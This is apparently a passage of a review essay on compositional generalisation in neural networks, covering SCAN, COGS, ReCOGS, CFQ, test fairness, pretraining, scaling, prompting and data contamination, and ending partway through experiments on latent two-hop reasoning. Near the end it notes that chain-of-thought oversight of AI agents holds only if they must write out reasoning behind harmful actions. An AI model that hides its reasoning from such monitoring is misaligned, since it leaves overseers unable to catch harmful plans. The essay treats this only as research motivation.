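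The model made errors on less than 1% of SCAN's lexical cases. On COGS, it was near-perfect on lexical cases but scored 0% on structural ones, probably because of how it was trained. For these benchmarks, Lake and Baroni had varied the meanings of words between episodes without introducing new sentence structures, so the model learned the kind of generalisation it was trained on.

Ordinary text may provide similar practice. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* reports that models can learn to combine new concepts within a prompt by training on many related tasks, and that large language models also learn to do this from large collections of text. It is less clear why next-word prediction should have this effect.

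### A general rule or a smaller gap

If a model succeeds after its training data becomes more varied, it may have learned a general rule, or the added data may have made the test less novel. In *Evaluating Compositional Generalization in Transformers*, Pruthi, D'Amour and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these possibilities. They trained small transformers to apply sequences of operations to strings of letters, such as sorting the letters or keeping only the vowels, and to output only the final result. Two different sequences can have the same overall effect, so a sequence that never appeared in training may be equivalent to one that did.

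When the operations were random substitutions of one letter for another, almost every sequence had a different effect. The models scored 0% on new sequences of every length from two to six, although they could apply familiar sequences to new strings. When the operations were more like ordinary programming functions, accuracy rose from nearly zero, when no test sequence had the same effect as a training sequence, to about 80%, when all of them did.

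The near-zero accuracy depends on a very broad definition of equivalence. Pruthi and colleagues counted two sequences as equivalent if they gave the same result for at least 1% of strings. When they required agreement on half of the strings, accuracy on sequences without an equivalent rose to 28%. They attribute this to weaker overlaps that the stricter definition misses. The random substitutions are clearer evidence because they leave almost no overlap to exploit.

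This kind of overlap cannot explain the results on SCAN's "jump" split. In Patel and colleagues' training data, the action JUMP appears only on its own, so no training command has the same output as "jump twice". The networks must have learned a pattern from other verbs and applied it to "jump". The same is true of modified subjects in COGS. Networks trained on more varied data can therefore learn rules that extend to new cases, although the difference between prepositional phrases and relative clauses on SLOG suggests that these rules are narrower than standard grammatical rules.

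The evidence on facts is less favourable. Karmim and colleagues' additions improved answers only about people who appeared in combined contexts, and Venuto and Venuto had to present each fact again in a special format. One likely reason is that the network can apply rules it already has to a new verb, while a new fact also has to be available in the layers that perform the second lookup.

Nearly all of these experiments used models that are tiny by current standards. Moisio and colleagues' SCAN models had about 1 million parameters, and the smallest GPT-2 has 124 million. Karmim and colleagues tested models with up to 774 million parameters and still found two-hop accuracy of 1% for held-out people. Patel and colleagues found that larger transformers tended to generalise worse on "jump" because they memorised the small training set, although adding verbs reduced this problem.

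Artificial training data also lacks passages that mention several related facts together, which are common in ordinary documents. Karmim and colleagues leave open whether such passages could replace the explicit combinations that their models needed.

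## Whether a learner can be expected to interpret an unseen structure

When training shows phrases like "the cake on the plate" only as objects, a learner could conclude that such phrases can go wherever noun phrases go, or that they occur only as objects. COGS counts the second conclusion as a mistake. If that conclusion is reasonable, a model's score of zero on the subject-modifier test is weak evidence about its ability to compose.

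Wu and colleagues consider the inference quite reasonable. Natural languages treat subjects and objects differently in many ways, and people presumably learn some of these restrictions because they never encounter certain kinds of sentence. Wu and colleagues still thought it worth testing whether a model can form the more general theory even when its training data suggests a restriction.

In *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks*, Jabbar, Condoravdi and Potts (2025) go further and argue that the test is ill-posed. Their example of a real restriction is the adjective "asleep". Most English adjectives can follow "is" or come before a noun, as in "the cat is sleepy" and "the sleepy cat". "Asleep" cannot come before a noun, so "the asleep cat" is wrong. A learner who has met a new adjective only after "is" cannot tell whether it can also come before a noun.

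The example concerns which sentences English allows, but COGS tests whether a model can work out what a given sentence means. People who would never say "the asleep cat" still understand it. Similarly, a learner who believed that modified phrases occur only as objects would be surprised by "The cake on the table burned", but could still work out that the cake burned. That belief is therefore a better reason for never producing such a sentence than for misinterpreting it.

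### The fairness condition

The objection draws on a definition of fairness from Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019), in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference*. They imagine a learner that is little more than a lookup table. For each training example, it receives the tree of parts and the correct result at every step, and it memorises what each operation returned for each input. A training set is fair if this learner then gets every possible example right, which is guaranteed when training shows every operation with every input it can receive.

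Their small example has eight formulas of the form "if A, then B". A is either true or false. B is an operator followed by true or false. The operator is either "not" or a dummy that changes nothing, written here as "just". Four of the eight formulas make a fair training set.

| Training formula | What the second half amounts to | Value of the whole |
|---|---|---|
| If true, then just false | False | False |
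| If true, then not false | True | True |
| If false, then not true | False | True |
| If false, then just true | True | True |

The learner can now evaluate "if true, then not true", which is missing from training. The third row shows that "not true" is false, and the first row shows that "if true, then" followed by something false is false. But if "not" had appeared only before "true", the data would not determine the meaning of "not false".

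Four formulas are enough because "if … then" receives only a truth value, whichever phrase produced it. Whether COGS meets the condition also depends on what a noun phrase passes on to the rest of the sentence. If "the cake on the table" passes on just a particular cake, as "the cake" does, the rule that joins subjects to verbs has already handled that kind of input. If modified phrases pass on a different kind of value, the rule has never received it. Moisio and colleagues take the second reading of the definition because the two kinds of phrase have different logical forms, and they note that all three structural cases in COGS then count as unfair. The COGS data don't determine which reading a learner should adopt, because they give only the final logical form and not the result at each step.

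Models can also fail fair tests. Geiger and colleagues built a fair dataset of sentence pairs with words like "every", "no" and "not", in which a model had to decide whether the first sentence entails the second, contradicts it or does neither. After 500,000 training examples, four standard networks of the time scored between 47% and 54%, compared with about 33% for guessing. Two networks that combined both sentences step by step along a single tree scored 80% and 90%. Missing information cannot explain that difference, so Geiger and colleagues attributed it to the architecture. Unlike COGS models, theirs were also trained on the correct answers for the intermediate steps, and every model failed without those answers.

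### Names compared with modified subjects

Jabbar and colleagues compared the subject-modifier test with a lexical case, in which names such as "Paula" appear in training only in isolation, while other names appear in sentences as both subjects and objects. They trained a small transformer of Wu and colleagues' design from scratch and obtained these accuracies.

| Test | COGS | ReCOGS |
|---|---|---|
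| In-distribution | 99% | 95% |
| Names seen only in isolation | 98% | 92% |
| Modified subjects | 0% | 1% |

They explain the contrast by how many things a model has to infer. It only has to recognise "Paula" as another name, since names already appear in the training data in every position the test uses. For modified subjects, recognising that all prepositional phrases are alike does not help, because none appears in a subject in the training data.

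To test this account, they changed how names appeared in the ReCOGS training data. The table gives accuracy on names that appear only in isolation during training.

| Change to the training data | Name as subject | Name as object |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 81% |
| "Paula" has a logical form like a verb's | 3% | 19% |
| No name ever appears as a subject | 22% | 40% |
| No name ever appears as an object | 85% | 62% |

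The usual ReCOGS entry for the name, `LAMBDA a . Paula(a)`, applies "Paula" to a thing. The altered entry, `LAMBDA a . LAMBDA e . Paula(e) AND theme(e, a)`, makes "Paula" an event that happens to something, like "freeze". The drop from 92% to 3% is strong evidence that the model uses the form of the entry to determine what kind of word "Paula" is. However, the change adds a misleading clue as well as removing a helpful one, so a model that relied on the altered entry should fail.

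The third row is a closer parallel to modified subjects, because it leaves a whole position empty. Accuracy on subjects fell from 92% to 22%, and Jabbar and colleagues conclude that such gaps make the subject-modifier test so hard. Their control experiment, in the last row, weakens this conclusion, because the model still interpreted 62% of names correctly as objects when the training data contained no names as objects. It could have relied on common nouns, which appear in both positions and have the same form of entry as names in ReCOGS. A gap in the data is evidently much less harmful when similar items fill the same position, which is also how Moisio and colleagues explain the benefit of more varied noun phrases. Jabbar and colleagues cannot explain why accuracy on objects fell further when they withheld subjects than when they withheld objects.

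### Adding evidence about modified subjects

In another experiment, Jabbar and colleagues added subjects with "beside" phrases to the training data, while phrases with "in" and "on" still appeared only in objects. Accuracy on the subject-modifier test rose from 4% to 87%. They argue that withholding such crucial information is clearly unfair. Moisio and colleagues reply that the addition turns a structural test into a lexical one, since the model now only has to treat "in" and "on" like "beside". The experiment shows that the model can use direct evidence about one preposition to interpret others. It also shows that the right answer is harder to find without that evidence, but not that the original test lacks one.

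Jabbar and colleagues also trained T5-base (220 million parameters) on ReCOGS to test whether pretraining helps. It scored 76% on modified subjects, which they attribute to the many modified subjects that must have appeared in its pretraining text. But Yao and Koller's T5 scored 0% on the same test in the original COGS notation, so such exposure is not enough by itself. ReCOGS uses a different notation, and some of its training sentences put a modified object before the verb. Either change may have helped T5 apply what it learned in pretraining.

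In a further experiment, Jabbar and colleagues tested how improbable modified subjects are to a small network trained only on ReCOGS sentences. They trained the network to fill in missing words, then gave it sentences like "Emma ate the cake ___ the table" and "The cake ___ the table burned". They recorded the surprisal of the most likely preposition, which is higher when the word is less probable. Surprisal averaged 0.89 when the blank followed an object and 5.35 when it followed a subject.

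They take the difference as a sign that modified subjects are hard to parse, which is in tension with Yao and Koller's conclusion that the encoder captures their structure. The measurement is good evidence that models learn a restriction from the training data, but weaker evidence that they have trouble interpreting modified subjects, since a reader can find "the asleep cat" very unexpected and still understand it.

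### What people do with the same gap

Kim and Smolensky (2024), in *Structural Generalization of Modification in Adult Learners of an Artificial Language*, agree that the COGS training data doesn't settle whether modifiers can appear in new positions. They see this as the purpose of the test, because a learner's choice between two conclusions that fit the data reveals its bias. If people mostly extend modifiers to new positions when faced with such a gap, it is fair to expect the same of a model meant to generalise as people do.

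Native English speakers learned an invented language of eight words: five nouns for shapes, verbs for hitting and hopping, and an adjective that follows its noun. The verb comes first, so the equivalent of "hit circle triangle-blue" means that the circle hit the blue triangle. Participants saw 20 short videos and typed a sentence for each. After a wrong answer, they had to type the correct sentence before continuing. In these sentences, the adjective modified only the verb's object.

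The test had 14 videos and gave no feedback. Five videos were repeated from training, five needed new sentences with familiar structures, and four needed a modified subject, as in "hit circle-blue triangle". Kim and Smolensky analysed answers only from participants who got all five repeated videos right.

In the first experiment, the adjective meant "blue". English also allows "the blue circle" as a subject, so participants may have followed English. The second experiment therefore used an adjective that described a shape that cracked as a result of the collision. English can express such a result for an object, as in "The man wiped the table clean", but "The man wiped the table exhausted" cannot mean that the wiping exhausted him.

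| | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Meaning of the adjective | Blue | Cracked by the collision |
| Participants with usable data | 68 | 112 |
| Participants who got all repeated videos right | 26 | 55 |
| Expected answers, familiar structures | 98% | 94% |
| Expected answers, modified subjects | 88% | 68% |

In the first experiment, 22 of the 26 successful learners used the expected structure every time. In the second, about half of the 55 did so, another 21 used a modified subject at least once, and seven never did. Most people extended the pattern, but some restricted it in a way that is scored as an error in COGS.

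One of Jabbar and colleagues' two objections is that participants may not have understood the second adjective as intended. Someone who typed the equivalent of "hit circle-cracked triangle" may have meant "the broken circle hit the triangle", which is ordinary English. When Kim and Smolensky asked participants what the word meant, many answered "broken" or "break". Kim and Smolensky argue that such answers do not show which grammar people had in mind, but then the answers cannot rule out the objection either.

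The other objection, which matters more for COGS, is that adults come to the experiment with a lifetime of language and practice at picking up patterns from a few examples, while a transformer trained from scratch has neither. The results show how experienced language users interpret an unseen structure, which makes them a reasonable standard for pretrained models, but they do not show that a learner with no other experience should interpret it the same way.

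Kim and Smolensky also departed from COGS by using an adjective instead of a prepositional phrase, because only 10% of participants learned the language in pilot studies with prepositional phrases. Their participants had to produce modified subjects, whereas COGS models have to interpret them. Production is probably the stricter test of whether people extend the pattern, because an unsure participant can leave the adjective out.

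Children may be a better comparison because they start with no language, but they do hear some modified subjects. In the speech to children that Kim and Linzen examined, prepositional phrases modified the subject of a statement 13 times and the object over 100 times. The experiment with "beside" shows that such partial evidence can be enough even for a small transformer, so children's success does not show that anyone can learn a structure without any examples of it. Kim and Linzen point out, however, that children are unlikely to hear modifiers in every possible position, such as the subject of a clause nested two levels deep, so they must fill at least some gaps without direct examples.

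### Whether the condition is necessary

In their formal definition, Geiger and colleagues present their condition as sufficient for fairness, meaning that any test that meets it is fair. They later call it a minimal requirement, which would make it necessary, so any test that failed to meet it would be unfair. Moisio and colleagues accept that the condition is sufficient but criticise Jabbar and colleagues for treating it as necessary. If it were necessary, researchers could never expect a model to generalise to a new structure.

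Moisio and colleagues argue from human ability, using a sentence whose 32-word subject describes a hedgehog that ate most of a cake and went to sleep in its burrow. Few readers will have seen that exact structure as a subject, yet they can understand it. This shows that people can handle new structures, but those readers have seen many other long subjects, so they are more like a model trained on varied data than one trained on COGS.

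A stronger argument is that a transformer in Moisio and colleagues' own experiments learned to interpret most modified subjects without seeing a subject that contained a prepositional phrase. The condition therefore cannot be necessary for every learner. It is strict because it describes what a lookup table needs, and a lookup table can treat two inputs as alike only if it has an entry for each. A learner that groups similar phrases needs fewer examples.

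Whether the test is fair therefore depends on the learner's assumptions as well as the data. Kim and Smolensky note that no finite set of examples can single out one generalisation unless the possible generalisations are limited in some way. Jabbar and colleagues come close to this view when they suggest telling a model that subjects and objects are both noun phrases. Given that assumption, the COGS training data supports the intended answer. AM-Parser has a similar assumption built in, while Moisio and colleagues' models had to learn it from varied examples.

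The remaining disagreement is about where the assumption should come from. The original COGS data gives it limited support, so a score of zero from a transformer trained on that data alone is weak evidence of a defect in the architecture. It is still evidence that transformers lack a bias that most of Kim and Smolensky's successful learners showed, whether those people were born with it or learned it from English.

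### An experiment that would decide the matter

None of these experiments tests a model trained on a wide range of ordinary text that contains no modified subjects. T5's pretraining text contained many, and the small transformers were trained only on artificial sentences. Researchers could fill this gap by pretraining two identical models on ordinary text. They would remove every sentence with a prepositional phrase in its subject from the first model's text, and the same number of other sentences from the second's. They would then train both models on ReCOGS and compare their scores on modified subjects.

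If the two models did about equally well, a learner with enough indirect evidence would not need direct examples, and it would be reasonable to expect any broadly trained model to interpret the structure correctly. If only the model trained on unfiltered text succeeded, T5's 76% probably depended on direct exposure. If both failed, the experiment would not show whether exposure matters, and the cause might be the notation or the models' size.

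*Finding Structure in Language Models* (2024) describes removing all sentences with modified subjects, such as "a sketch of lights", from a natural corpus and training a language model on the rest. The test is whether the model prefers "A sketch of lights doesn't appear" to "A sketch of lights don't appear". The model could get this right by combining two facts: verbs agree with the main noun of their subject, and the main noun of "a sketch of lights" is "sketch". It can learn the second fact from sentences where such phrases are objects.

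Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, report that removing the direct evidence for a construction in this way generally has modest effects. They then looked for the indirect evidence that compensates for the missing sentences, using 15 grammatical phenomena and transformers with about 67 million parameters. For each phenomenon, they estimated how strongly every training sentence affected the model's preference for grammatical sentences. They then removed the 60,000 most influential sentences that did not contain the construction, about 2.5% of the corpus.

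Models retrained without these sentences lost a median of about 12 percentage points more accuracy than models retrained without 60,000 similar random ones, even though the direct examples stayed in the corpus. The removed sentences tended to share part of the construction's structure. However, some of the largest losses were on phenomena that the models had barely learned in the first place.

These results make it plausible that a model could learn about modified subjects from other sentences, but choosing between "doesn't" and "don't" is easier than producing a full logical form. Dai and colleagues also cite studies in which models failed to generalise to some constructions. The filtering must also be thorough, because the experiment with "beside" shows how much direct examples can help. *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument* (2026) describes a filtering method that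 uses rules that deliberately remove too much, followed by a manual check of a random sample.

Researchers cannot remove an adult's experience with modified subjects in English, so the comparison with people will remain imperfect. But they could give the model trained on filtered text the same 20 examples that Kim and Smolensky gave their participants. If the model also used the adjective to modify subjects, people's preference for the general rule need not come from hearing modified subjects in English.

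## Whether pretraining and larger models remove the failures

On ReCOGS, a small transformer trained from scratch interpreted almost no modified subjects correctly, while the pretrained T5-base got 76% right. Pretraining may have taught T5 to combine familiar parts in new ways, or T5 may have already seen the withheld combination in its pretraining text, in which case the test no longer measures generalisation. Both explanations could be partly true. To tell them apart, researchers need to test combinations that are missing from both the pretraining text and the benchmark's training data.

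### Replacing the held-out words

COGS uses "hedgehog" in only one training sentence, as a subject, but T5's pretraining text almost certainly uses the word as an object too. *Uncontrolled Lexical Exposure Leads to Overestimation of Compositional Generalization in Pretrained Models* (Kim, Linzen and Smolensky, 2022) compares this to running the wug test with a real word. In that test, a child hears that a creature is called a wug and has to name two of them. A child who answers "wugs" must be applying a rule, since the word is invented. If the experimenter asked about slugs instead, the child might just remember the plural.

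Kim and colleagues replaced the held-out words in COGS in two ways, then fine-tuned T5-base (trained the pretrained model further) on the modified benchmark. The first method used invented strings of letters such as "bahufowu", which T5 splits into familiar word pieces. They searched the pretraining text to confirm that the strings never occurred in it. The second method added new tokens to T5's vocabulary, each with an embedding (the list of numbers that represents the token) that pretraining had never adjusted.

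They also wrote a control test that uses the held-out words only in roles those words had in training, such as "hedgehog" as the subject of a new sentence. This measures how hard the words are to handle without a new combination. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Held-out words | All of COGS | 18 lexical cases | Control test, familiar roles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real English words | 83 | 96 | 97 |
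| Invented strings (four kinds) | 64–69 | 74–80 | 70–78 |
| New tokens, random starting embeddings | 32 | 37 | 79 |
| New tokens, starting from the average embedding | 6 | 7 | 38 |

Kim and colleagues conclude that earlier work had substantially overestimated how well pretrained models generalise. In the control test, however, T5 did at least as well on new roles as on familiar ones with all four kinds of invented string, so most of the drop with these strings seems to come from handling an odd word rather than from using it in a new role. The new tokens are better evidence of a failure to compose. With random starting embeddings, T5 used them correctly 79% of the time in familiar roles but only 37% in new ones. T5 was able to produce the new tokens, since about 97% of its answers to the lexical cases contained at least one, so an inability to produce them does not explain the gap.

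A model with a general rule for nouns should apply it to any noun, however the noun is represented. T5 did not, but Kim and colleagues note that invented strings are closer than new embeddings to the unfamiliar words models are given in practice, and to the invented words used in experiments on people. It is unclear what a new embedding would correspond to in a person.

Pretraining could even lower accuracy. When Kim and colleagues used new tokens with T5-small, the model scored 75% without pretraining and 28% when fully pretrained. They describe this as performance getting worse with more pretraining data, but the trend is weak. Accuracy fell to 52% after 50 million tokens of pretraining, rose to 79% after 100 million and was still 72% after a billion. The fully pretrained model was also trained on different text. Sun and colleagues extended the word-replacement experiment and again found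 that accuracy fell sharply for pretrained models but not for models trained from scratch.

Still, earlier exposure to the held-out words cannot explain all the benefits of pretraining. In *Compositional generalization in semantic parsing with pretrained transformers*, Orhan (2021) found that models pretrained only on languages other than English, or only on computer code, did significantly better on SCAN and COGS than models trained from scratch. Such text rarely contains the held-out words in English sentences, although code does include English names and comments. Pretraining on protein sequences mostly lowered the scores, so the benefit seems to require data that somewhat resembles language.

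### Larger and deeper models

New words test only lexical generalisation. Kim and colleagues' results for the original COGS show that T5 failed on the structural cases even without new words as a control.

| Model | Lexical cases | Structural cases |
|---|---|---|
| T5-base, no pretraining | 51% | 0% |
| T5-base | 96% | 5% |
| T5-large | 97% | 0% |
| T5-xl | 83% | 0.1% |
| T5-xxl | 97% | 0.6% |

T5-xxl has about 11 billion parameters, 50 times as many as T5-base. Its pretraining text must have included many modified subjects, so its failure on them cannot be due to lack of exposure. That exposure makes the failure more informative than a success, which would have been hard to interpret. The failure may still have more to do with the notation than with composition, since T5-base did far better on modified subjects in ReCOGS.

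Larger models usually have more layers as well as more parameters, and the extra layers might let them combine parts in more steps. Petty, van Steenkiste and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of Depth on Compositional Generalization in Transformer Language Models*, separated depth from size by narrowing each layer as they added more. They built models with 41, 134 and 374 million parameters, pretrained them on English text and fine-tuned them on COGS and three other tasks.

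Deeper models generalised better than shallower ones of the same size, even when Petty and colleagues compared them at points where they predicted ordinary text equally well. But most of the benefit came from the first few layers, with accuracy levelling off at four to six layers on COGS and at two to four on the variable-free version, though both express the same sentences. Nearly all the improvement was in lexical cases, and even the deepest of the largest models failed on structural ones. For models of comparable size, *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?* (2024) cites accuracies of nearly 90% on lexical cases and nearly 0% on structural ones, or over 95% and 10% without variables.

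Petty and colleagues suggest that using the same weights in every layer might help, because joining two phrases is a similar operation at every level of a sentence. Kohli and colleagues later found that this kind of weight sharing helped with two-hop questions.

Model size made more difference on CFQ. *Compositional Semantic Parsing with Large Language Models* (Drozdov, Schärli and colleagues, 2022) lists average scores on CFQ's hard splits of 34.6% for T5-base, 40.9% for T5-large and 49.5% for a T5 with 3 billion parameters. Changing the output notation helped much more, raising T5-large from 40.9% to 80.2%.

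### Scaling with known training data

In all these experiments, the pretraining text contained an unknown number of the test combinations. Redhardt, Akram and Schug (2025), in *Scaling can lead to compositional generalization*, avoided this by generating all their data. Their main task works as follows:

1. They create a set of modules, each of which is a grid of weights for a small neural network.
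2. A task selects a few modules, multiplies each by a number between 0.5 and 1, and adds them together. The sum defines one particular small network.
3. The model receives an input and a description of the selected modules. It has to predict the small network's output.
4. During training, the model sees only some of the possible tasks. The test uses the others.

Choosing 3 modules out of 16 gives 560 combinations, and choosing 6 out of 32 gives about 906,000, so memorising every combination soon becomes impractical. Redhardt and colleagues mainly tested multilayer perceptrons, which have no attention and no built-in way of keeping the modules apart.

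These networks generalised better as the number of training tasks grew and, given enough data, as the networks themselves grew. The number of training tasks they needed rose more slowly than the total number of tasks. With 16 modules, three per task, large enough networks scored between 0.95 and 1.00 (1 is perfect prediction) for all six ways of describing the task, including one that gave only examples of inputs and outputs. Redhardt and colleagues also proved that a network can approximate every such task with a number of units that grows only in proportion to the number of modules, but the proof does not show that training will find such a network.

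Success depended on which tasks the training data covered:

- Every module has to appear in training.
- No group of modules may appear only with one another. If modules 1 to 8 never mix with modules 9 to 16, different sets of modules can fit the training data equally well and still disagree about mixed tasks, so no learner could know which answer is right.
- Modules that appear only rarely lower the score. A few very common ones do no harm.

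In these experiments, more data meant more distinct combinations. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, report that the diversity of the data matters for image models, but the amount alone does not. Despite their titles, the two papers largely agree, and both support the view of Moisio and colleagues that variety in the training data is what counts. Transformers learned from fewer tasks than perceptrons did, so architecture still affects how much data a model needs.

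Adding modules together is simpler than building a sentence, because the order of the modules makes no difference. Pruthi and colleagues studied tasks that apply operations in sequence and found that accuracy fell as the test placed operations in positions where they had been rare in training, even for models trained to write out every intermediate result. Moving a modifier from object to subject is a similar shift in position, so Redhardt and colleagues' results give little reason to expect that larger models will pass the subject-modifier test.

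### What prompted models score

Users of large models usually prompt them with a few examples instead of fine-tuning them. According to *A Survey on Compositional Generalization in Applications* (2023), a 2022 study by Qiu and colleagues found that prompted models got better at semantic parsing as their size increased, while fine-tuned models mostly stayed level or got worse. The prompted models still did worse than smaller fine-tuned ones.

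Better prompts improved language models' compositional generalisation. In least-to-most prompting, the model breaks a problem into simpler ones and solves them in order, using each answer in the next step. For the SCAN command "look around right thrice and walk twice", it starts with "look right" and then does "look around right". For CFQ and COGS, Drozdov and colleagues used a series of prompts to have the model parse each sentence. A program then selected worked examples that resembled parts of the sentence, and the model translated simpler sentences before the full one.

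All the scores in the table are for code-davinci-002, an OpenAI model of the GPT-3 generation trained on code.

| Benchmark | Notation | Prompt | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SCAN (Zhou and colleagues, 2022) | Original | Least-to-most, 14 worked translations | 99.7% |
| CFQ, 500 questions from one hard split | Readable names for relations | Worked examples only | 80.8% |
| CFQ, same questions | Readable names for relations | Chain of thought | 87.2% |
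| CFQ, same questions | Readable names for relations | Least-to-most with selected examples | 94.4% |
| CFQ, all three hard splits | Readable names for relations | Least-to-most with selected examples | 95.0% |
| COGS | Variable-free | Least-to-most with selected examples | 99.2% |

Drozdov and colleagues' overall score of 99.2% on COGS requires an average of at least 94% on the structural cases, even if every lexical answer was right. Jabbar and colleagues write in the abstract of *Distinguishing fair from unfair compositional generalization tasks* that "no present-day models get any traction" on the subject-modifier test, but that is not true of Drozdov and colleagues' result. However, Jabbar and colleagues used the original COGS notation and ReCOGS, whereas Drozdov and colleagues' model never had to number a variable.

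The prompts also supplied much of the structure. One prompt had the model remove the outermost "that" clause from a sentence, and Drozdov and colleagues applied it repeatedly until no such clauses remained. This procedure handles up to 12 levels of nesting. The model could evidently carry out each step, but people designed the procedure, much as they designed the rules of AM-Parser.

The 80.8% for worked examples alone is therefore more informative about the model itself. T5 with 3 billion parameters scored 65.0% on the same split after training on about 96,000 examples. The readable names do not seem to explain the difference, because T5-base scored about the same with and without Drozdov and colleagues' changes to the data. But the 80.8% comes from a vote among 16 answers, which raises accuracy.

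More recently, in *Reinforcement Learning for Compositional Generalization with Outcome-Level Optimization*, Fu and Liu (2026) tested two smaller, fine-tuned models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, using the original notations.

| Benchmark | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| SCAN, length split | 11.9% | 18.4% |
| SCAN, "turn left" split | 69.0% | 78.1% |
| COGS | 81.1% | 82.1% |
| CFQ, average of the hard splits | 81.1% | 78.7% |

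Reinforcement learning, which rewards the model for correct final answers, raised the best scores by 1 to 12 points. Even so, both models did worse on "turn left" than Lake and Baroni's best recurrent network, which scored 90% in 2017. Their best COGS scores, 83% and 84%, are about the same as the much smaller T5-base's. A model could score 86% by getting only the lexical cases right, so these scores are no evidence of structural generalisation. The models clearly improve on T5 only on CFQ, which had been public for years when developers trained them.

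A model's scores after fine-tuning may also be a poor guide to what it can do when prompted. *On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning* (2025) found that models generally drew more inferences from information in the prompt than from the same information learned through fine-tuning.

No paper from 2025 or 2026 appears to report a score for a prompted frontier model on SCAN, CFQ, COGS or SLOG. The large models in Wei's April 2026 comparison on SLOG are still fine-tuned T5 and LLaMA, which score about 40%. Researchers have tested newer models on related tasks. For example, *A Theorem-Proving-Based Evaluation of Neural Semantic Parsing* (2025) prompted GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5 with five examples to write logical formulas, but for sentences from outside these benchmarks. The old scores are therefore weak evidence about today's strongest models, which may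 do much better.

The closest evidence on more recent models comes from puzzles. In *COGITAO* (2025), a model has to apply a sequence of transformations, such as rotating a shape or moving it up, to a grid. Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's o3 did reasonably well on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. The paper attributes this to a fundamental gap in how current architectures recombine information. However, the models did significantly better when the prompt called a transformation "rotate90" instead of "t2". A model given "t2" has to work out what the transformation does before combining it with another, so some of the errors may come from that step.

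### Three kinds of contamination

A model's training data can undermine these benchmarks in three ways. Most directly, it may include the test sentences and their logical forms, because COGS has been public since 2020 and SCAN and CFQ for longer. It may also include papers and code that explain the rules of the notation. Finally, COGS sentences are simple English, so ordinary text contains many of the combinations that the benchmark withholds. Xu and colleagues call this last problem combination leakage.

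T5's pretraining text dates from 2019, so only combination leakage can have affected it. All three kinds of leakage could affect recent models, and developers rarely publish enough about the training data for anyone to check.

Drozdov and colleagues offer two arguments that code-davinci-002 had not memorised the answers. The first is that it did worse with worked examples alone than with least-to-most prompting. This is the weaker argument, because a model that had memorised some of the answers could still benefit from better prompts. The second is that least-to-most prompting made it translate intermediate sentences that could not have been in its training data, which is a good reason to rule out simple copying. Neither argument rules out combination leakage, since the model was trained on a great deal of English.

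Ordinary text does not include logical forms, so a model that has read "The cake on the table burned" many times still has to work out how to write its meaning in COGS notation. Combination leakage makes the sentence familiar but does not supply its logical form, and T5-xxl's results show that this familiarity can help very little.

### What a clean test would need

Invented words are the easiest control, provided that testers search the pretraining text for them and also test them in familiar roles as a control. *LLMs are not stochastic parrots* (2026) extends the idea to whole categories of words. Some of its tasks replace all English content words with invented ones, and others replace only the function words, the nouns or the main verbs. The prompt states that the language is otherwise identical to English. This method suits lexical tests but is less suited to structural ones, because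 a modified subject in such a language has the same structure as in English, and the model already knows that structure.

Structural tests need an unpublished grammar. Kim and Smolensky's artificial language is a possible starting point, but its structures may not be new to a large model, because Welsh and Irish also put the verb first and most adjectives after the noun. A program could generate a different grammar for every test, so that publishing one test would not reveal the grammar of the next. Very deep nesting is a simpler option. Kim and colleagues think it likely that six or more levels never occur in ordinary text, so newly written sentences that deep would probably be new to any model.

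When the training data is known, researchers can measure how new each combination is. Peng, Uselis and colleagues, in *CLIP Models Generalize Less Than Compositional Benchmarks Suggest*, did this for models that match images with captions. On artificial data, accuracy fell steadily as fewer of the test combinations had appeared in training. Measuring this for sentence structures is harder, because researchers would have to parse the whole pretraining text instead of searching it for a word. Pruthi and colleagues would count a combination of operations as new only if its overall effect is also new.

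The test should also count any logical form with the right meaning as correct, which a theorem prover can check, and include each question both with and without written steps. Drozdov and colleagues reached 99.2% on COGS with a 2022 model by using a carefully designed procedure to break each sentence down. That result doesn't show how the same model would have done on the structural cases with only a few examples and an immediate answer required.

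## Whether models combine facts without written steps or recall the answer

When a model immediately answers "Yoko Ono" to "Who is the spouse of the performer of *Imagine*?", it may have identified John Lennon and then recalled his wife. But *Imagine* and Yoko Ono also appear together in many texts, so the model may have linked them without identifying Lennon. A test that counts only right answers cannot distinguish between these two possibilities.

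A model can also answer correctly by guessing. Suppose a test asks for the language spoken in each celebrity's country of birth, and the answer is English 40% of the time. A model that always answers "English" scores 40% without identifying any of the countries.

### Removing questions that allow a shortcut

In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang and colleagues introduce SOCRATES, a dataset designed to block these shortcuts. They chose the relations and facts carefully, then excluded any question whose first entity and answer might have appeared together in training. They also removed cases where a model might be guessing or responding to only part of the question.

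Their measure, latent composability, is the share of questions that a model answers correctly without written steps when it knows both facts. This is roughly the reverse of the compositionality gap. The best models reached 80% when the bridge entity was a country but 5% when it was a year. Models did much better with chain of thought.

The 80% for country bridge entities is hard to attribute to shortcuts, but a model with a general procedure for chaining facts should not drop to 5% when the bridge entity is a year. One possible reason for the drop is that models get more practice with countries in training. There are only about 200 countries, and ordinary text often discusses their capitals, languages and leaders, frequently in passages about someone from that country. Text that uses an unnamed year to reach a further fact is probably much rarer.

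The filter is also limited because researchers can only estimate which names occurred together. Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argue in *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* that filtering text on this scale is too difficult to support strong conclusions about memorisation. They taught models invented facts instead.

### Teaching models invented facts

Balesni and colleagues study latent reasoning because it affects whether people can oversee AI agents by reading their chains of thought. This oversight is reliable only if the agents need to write down the reasoning behind harmful actions.

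The researchers invented 693 pairs of facts, such as that Russ is married to Hay and that Hay was born in a city called Showing. They then fine-tuned Llama 3 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B, GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o on these facts. For 450 of the pairs, the training data also included the two-hop question, answered both with and without written steps, to teach the models to combine the facts. For the other 243, it included only the separate facts. Each question and answer appeared in 30 different wordings, so that the models would learn the facts and not just particular sentences.

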